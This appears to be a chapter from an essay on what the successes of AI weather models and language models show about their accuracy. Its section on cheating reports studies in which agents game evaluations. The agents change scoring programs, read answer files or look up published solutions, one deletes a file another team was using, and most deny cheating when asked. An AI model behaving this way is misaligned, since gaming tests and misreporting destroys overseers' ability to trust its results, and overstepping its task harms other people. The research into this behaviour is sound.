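In Hakim and Masanam's experiments with Pangu-Weather, the effects of a local disturbance spread outward at realistic speeds. The researchers had expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the model's training prevented this. The result is good evidence that Pangu-Weather had learned how pressure, wind and moisture affect one another, and not only which weather maps usually follow which. But Hakim and Masanam compared the results only roughly with textbook behavior and did not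 run the same experiments in a physics-based model. The disturbances were also of ordinary strength, so the experiments don't show whether the same relationships would hold in an extreme storm.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing strong storms from the training data of another model, FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For a second, they left out every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones and a quarter of the data. For a third, they removed a random quarter of the data but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

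The versions trained on strong storms forecast new ones fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without them failed, producing storms whose pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, when a Category 5 storm in ERA5 is below 970. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that it would weaken. Yet it was about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest ones, so no number of those successes could have shown a forecaster which version would fail.

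Two other versions of FourCastNet were trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Both did much better in that basin than the version trained without any strong tropical cyclones. They predicted that every tested storm there would intensify, many of them to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. What FourCastNet learned about strong storms in one ocean therefore carried over to another, even though its inputs include information about location.

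FourCastNet did not apply what it had learned from storms outside the tropics to tropical ones. All versions were trained on middle-latitude storms with pressures well below 988 hectopascals, but those storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and their winds are less closely tied to their pressure. FourCastNet seems to have learned how a kind of storm behaves up to the greatest strength in its training data, but not a rule that also covers stronger ones.

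Even the version with all the data broke a basic physical relation. Above the layer of air near the ground, the wind V at distance r from a cyclone's center should roughly satisfy

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + f × V

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the pull of the low pressure, and the right side is the outward push on the circling air. ERA5's Category 5 storms satisfy this equation, but FourCastNet's did not within about 200 kilometers of the center. Pangu-Weather had approached a similar balance in a gentle disturbance. The two are different models, so the strength of the storms may not be the only reason.

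### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 millimeters of rain on the area around Dubai in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS, a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, both predicted more than 50 millimeters, although the most in the training data for that area was 33. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked whether GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai or learned from equally heavy ones elsewhere.

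Researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 millimeters of rain in 12 hours. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai then fell to slightly more than 30 millimeters, although it still predicted the right winds and pressures. GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for Dubai therefore depend on what it has learned about rain elsewhere.

The researchers also take this as evidence that GraphCast doesn't extrapolate, but in the altered data, rain from such storms stops increasing at 30 millimeters. Even a model that could extrapolate well should have learned that limit. The cyclone experiment is better evidence, because it removed the strong storms without changing how the remaining ones behaved.

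A weather model can underpredict extreme rain even when its training data includes comparable storms. GraphCast predicted between 30 and 60 millimeters for five storms that each brought at least 90 in 12 hours, although its training data included a similar storm that brought 126. Part of the reason is how training measures error. If a model predicts a narrow band of heavy rain slightly too far east, it is penalized both where the rain fell and where it wrongly predicted rain, so a blurred forecast with a lower peak can score better. Such training can improve a model's average score while making it less accurate about extremes, so a good average score is weak evidence that its predicted peaks are right.

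### Newer cyclone forecasts

Newer models produce many possible forecasts instead of a single one that blurs the possibilities together. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested three of these models on 178 tropical cyclones. The best, FGN, predicted storm positions better than the European Centre's physics-based system did for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they compared from 2025, but the winds it forecast were still too weak.

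FGN's storms had a realistic relationship between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. FGN's training scored each variable at each place separately, so it never directly rewarded this relationship. The result is therefore closer to a novel prediction than an accurate wind forecast would be. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so the result does not show that FGN predicts the right wind for a given pressure.

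Chalumeau and colleagues also note that ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a model can reproduce its training data accurately and still be wrong about real storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that also learned from a dedicated database of cyclones. It predicts intensity better than specialized regional models and is more than a day ahead of the best global models in predicting a storm's path. Learned global models therefore don't have to underestimate cyclone winds.

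This record is evidence that WeatherNext Cyclones accurately forecasts storms like those in its database, but it doesn't show whether the model could forecast a storm stronger than all of them. The researchers who studied the Dubai storm did not repeat the removal experiment on GraphCast or AIFS, because training such models from scratch is very expensive. Without such an experiment, a good forecast of a record storm may show only that the model was trained on a similar one from somewhere else.

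## What broad competence in general-purpose AI is evidence of

A cyclone model does one job, so its successes all test the same kind of knowledge. The most capable general-purpose AI systems of late 2026 do many jobs. They are language models, networks that first learn to continue text and then get further training. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that leading models have matched or beaten people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. OpenAI advertises its GPT-6 Astra as the best model in the world at operating a computer. Success with such different kinds of problem most impressed Whewell. But a language model can pass a test for reasons that have little to do with accuracy about the subject, and researchers have ways to check for such reasons.

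### Proteins that nobody had made before

Some successes are on problems whose answers were not in any training set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, describes new proteins designed by general-purpose models. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the shapes of five target proteins and designed small proteins to stick to them. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9 percent) bound their targets. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of targets.

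A chain of 60 amino acids has about 10⁷⁸ possible sequences, and almost none would bind a given target, so one success in nine is far more than luck would produce. But the number of successes varied widely by target. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 for one target and one for another.

GPT-6.2 also had help from specialized models, which supplied the amino acids for the shapes it designed and chose which candidates to test. The result therefore supports the accuracy of the whole procedure. Researchers could find out how much GPT-6.2's shapes contributed by putting shapes from a much weaker model through the same tools and comparing how many of the designs bind.

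In a second experiment, the GPT-6 models rewrote the three binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new versions bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound. These rates of 70 and 66 percent are much higher than the 10.9 percent, but the task was easier because the models started from proteins that already worked.

### Answers seen in training

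Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, are often less novel than these proteins. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from public software projects, and a model has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

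Together, these flaws can make a high score suspicious. Suppose a test accepts only a function with the name the original programmer chose, and the task description doesn't include that name. A good programmer would usually fail, while a model that had seen the original fix could pass.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later reported that the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Much of this is probably real improvement, but because the tasks are public, newer models may also have trained on them. The usual remedy is to test models on questions written after their training ended or kept secret.

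Contamination could also affect the protein results. On MotifBench, a computer-scored test of designing a protein around a required fragment, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7 percent of its designs, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. According to oaoage, OpenAI warns that memorization may have affected some of its benchmarks. Memorization is a weaker explanation of the laboratory results, because nobody had made those proteins before. But one target was PD-L1, which several cancer drugs bind, and a model could have reused a published way of binding to it.

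Some sceptics think that language models only repeat their training data. Millière and Buckner compare this view to a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which a machine converses by looking up every reply in an enormous list. They answer that language models memorize some passages word for word, but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and can memorize only a limited amount.

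### Surface cues

A model can also answer new questions correctly by relying on a superficial pattern. For example, it might match each verb to the nearest noun. That shortcut works for most sentences but fails for "The keys to the cabinet are", where the verb agrees with "keys" and the nearest noun is "cabinet". Modern language models usually choose the right verb in such sentences.

Millière and Buckner describe two further checks. Researchers trained models only on sentences whose subject and verb are next to each other, and the models still made verbs agree with distant subjects. Other researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and the model got worse at agreement. The same kind of intervention showed that the Othello network used its internal representation of the board.

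The evidence against the shortcut is good for grammar. It is more mixed in other areas because small changes to a question's wording sometimes make a model's performance drop sharply. Such a drop suggests that the original success depended on the wording, but the model may still have had the relevant information, since something unrelated to the subject, such as a confusing instruction, can also cause a failure.

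### Cheating and the test setup

Language models increasingly work as agents, which take many steps on a computer to finish a task. An agent can then pass by cheating, for example by changing the program that scores it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates of cheating in 25 scenarios. In one of them, described by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates differ enormously between models:

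| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and we can't use them to infer what share of a model's successes on another test were genuine.

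*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis 2026) measured how often 22 models passed 23 cybersecurity tasks by cheating. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent of the time without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading files that contained the answers. The worst-affected model's score was about five times its score without cheating. Explicit warnings reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

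The amount of cheating researchers find depends on how they look for it. Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3 percent of the logs it examined from a cybersecurity benchmark. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni 2026) builds loopholes into its tasks and automatically detects when an agent uses them, so it does not rely on human or AI judges.

An agent that finds the answer file has accurate information about how the test computer stores its files, but not about cryptography. The agent might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so the 26.1 percent may understate what the models could do.

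The software around a model can affect its score without any cheating. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored below 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

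A setup can determine, for example, how much of its earlier play a model can consult. Rowbottom and colleagues credit success to everything that turns inputs into outputs, which here includes the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with one piece of software and 70.3 percent with another, and each score is a result of the model and software combined. Both scores are far above what any model achieved in March, so the adapted setup explains only part of the success.

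### How many tests a list of benchmarks amounts to

Even genuine successes may each add little evidence if they tend to occur together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. This method from psychology looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation, and scores on every benchmark depended strongly on it.

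Earlier studies also found strong connections. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews one in which Burnell and colleagues explained the scores of 29 models by three factors: language modeling, comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. The sample was small, and the three factors fitted the scores less well than social scientists normally require. Ilić and Gignac later proposed a single factor they called Artificial General Ability.

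If one factor explains 75 percent of the variation, the correlation between two benchmarks is typically about 0.75. Averaging n scores whose correlations are all r reduces their variation across models as much as averaging this many unrelated scores:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation between benchmarks | Ten benchmarks amount to | A hundred benchmarks amount to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
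| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.75, we learn almost nothing new about how a model compares with others by adding ninety more benchmarks of the same kind. But this doesn't mean that a model's ten successes count as only 1.3 successes when we use them as evidence of its accuracy.

Suppose half of all models are accurate and pass any test with probability 0.9, while the other half are inaccurate and pass with probability 0.3. Within each half, passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the next, so each success is as strong evidence of accuracy as the first, as with the independent successes of a scientific theory. Yet across all the models, passing one test correlates with passing another at 0.375, because the accurate models tend to pass both. A realist would therefore expect a common factor in test results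 if accuracy differs from model to model.

The factor could also reflect memorization or skill at picking up cues. Larger models memorize more text and may pick up cues better, and either ability would raise many scores at once. Comparing 156 models of very different quality also strengthens the correlations, just as height and reading ability correlate among children of different ages. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses the same kind of analysis, stresses that its analogy with human test-takers is mathematical, not cognitive. Researchers would learn more by selecting models that fail on reworded questions and checking whether their successes on the original questions still correlate.

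The best additional evidence comes from tests that require a model to succeed in a different way. A model can't use cues in the wording of exam questions to design a protein that binds in a laboratory, and a memorized bug fix won't help it play an unfamiliar game. A few successes on tasks this different may therefore be stronger evidence than a long list of exam scores.

### What a model inherits from human text

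A language model's successes can be very different and still have a common source, because the model learns so much from what people have written. A model trained only on chemistry books from 1785 would explain burning by phlogiston. It would also correctly predict the result of Priestley's experiment with lead calx, because he had reported it. Its correct answer would not be new evidence for phlogiston, because treating it as new would count Priestley's experiment twice.

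If a textbook is right, a modern model that agrees with it is also right, and that accuracy is useful. But their agreement is not independent evidence that the textbook is right. The model can also repeat popular errors. In 2021, Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked language models 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The best model answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Developers have since trained models to avoid many such mistakes, but that training works best on errors that somebody has already noticed.

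Besides theories, text describes a vast number of events, actions and consequences, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. A model that learns to continue "she let go of the glass and" is learning to predict the result of an action, and other sentences can train it to infer which action led to a result. It may also find regularities in these descriptions that none of the writers noticed. Many models also learn by trying tasks and being scored, for example on whether a program runs, which can correct errors they learned from text. Millière and Buckner therefore reject the argument that language models can only predict words because they were trained to predict words.

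How direct the evidence is depends on what we take the model to be about. Ladyman and Nefdt argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of human language. On their view, a good model can capture modal structure, which includes what could happen and what depends on what, without describing the underlying mechanism. Realists take lasting predictive success as a sign that a model has captured such structure, though Ladyman and Nefdt grant that success does not imply this. So success at continuing text is fairly direct evidence of accuracy about how people write. It is evidence of accuracy about the stars only to the extent that people write accurately about them, or that the text includes enough observations to correct people's errors.

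According to 凤凰网, when GPT-6.2 designed a protein to bind a target called IL-7Rα, it first proposed how the two might fit together, then wrote code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support this. Biochemists already knew the general principles, but nobody had worked out the particular proteins it designed. The successful designs are good evidence that the model can apply those principles accurately to new cases, but weak evidence that it has discovered any principle that biochemists lack.

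### Whether separately trained models converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that when separately trained models end up with similar internal representations, it may be because they are all approaching an accurate picture of the same world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. To test it, they compared image models with language models, using about a thousand images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that an image model represented most similarly, and the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to the image's own caption. They then counted how many of those ten captions belonged to the ten images.

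Better language models agreed more with the image models. The best reached an overlap of about 16 percent, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. This is clear evidence that the models have something in common, but most of the neighbors still differed. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how to interpret such a modest figure.

Shared data may explain much of the similarity. Even if an image model and a language model trained on different files, people photograph and write about the same things, such as dogs and kitchens, so the models could be converging on the world as people record it. Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that a model also trained on satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would lose the peculiarities of any one collection. The added variety would help, but people also chose what those instruments measure and how to label the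 results.

Errors help distinguish the two explanations. If models were converging only because they were getting closer to the truth, they would agree more often on right answers, but we wouldn't expect their wrong answers to match more often than chance. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random mistakes on the four-option questions would match about a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

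Some of the agreement among language models on wrong answers may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead models that have nothing else in common. These shared errors are still a good reason not to treat agreement among several models as independent confirmation. Researchers could test the role of shared data directly by planting the same false pattern in the training data of several models of different design and checking whether they converge on it.

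A lack of convergence wouldn't show that models are inaccurate, either. The two orbit networks both forecast well, but one seemed to track forces and the other ellipses.

### World models or familiar patterns

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting text well requires understanding what the text is about. Suppose a detective novel ends with the words "the murderer is" and a model has to supply the name. To do this reliably for new novels, it would have to follow the plot and work out who the murderer is. This is a no-miracles argument, and it is good to the extent that no shortcut works. But a model could also do fairly well by naming a character who seems innocent, or by having read a review that gave away the ending.

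The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models lack robust world models. In 2025 he pointed out that models that could recite the rules of chess still made illegal moves. Millière and Buckner discuss a related view, that language models succeed on tasks close to their training examples but fail to generalize reliably beyond them.

Illegal moves do not settle whether a model's information about the rules of chess is accurate. A model can also break the rules because it has lost track of where the pieces are, much as the taxi network made illegal turns when it lost track of the taxi. But a person who knows chess rarely loses track so badly, so Marcus was right to see the mistakes as a sign of unreliability.

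The results on ARC-AGI-3 are stronger evidence against the sceptics. Its games are unfamiliar and come without rules, so a model has to find out how each game responds to its actions and use that information to reach a goal. In a comment published by OpenAI, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called GPT-6 Astra "a meaningful step change" in solving novel environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. Scores on the standard setup rose from under 1 percent to 70.3 percent in eight months, which makes it hard to maintain the general claim that language models cannot learn how a new environment works.

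A sceptic can reply that developers may have trained their models on similar games after March, which would make the environments less unfamiliar than they look. One could test this by changing the games in ways that no designer has used before, as researchers did with protein pockets, and seeing how far the scores fall. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because it requires competence at many different goals in each environment, not just at winning.

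Sceptics have a stronger case when they say that competence is uneven. According to oaoage, the GPT-6 models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which AlphaFold 2 does extremely well. Yet they can design new proteins that bind their targets. A scientist who could design such proteins would usually understand a good deal about predicting structure, but these models can design them despite being weak at structure prediction, as Freeborn's account of fractured understanding would lead us to expect.
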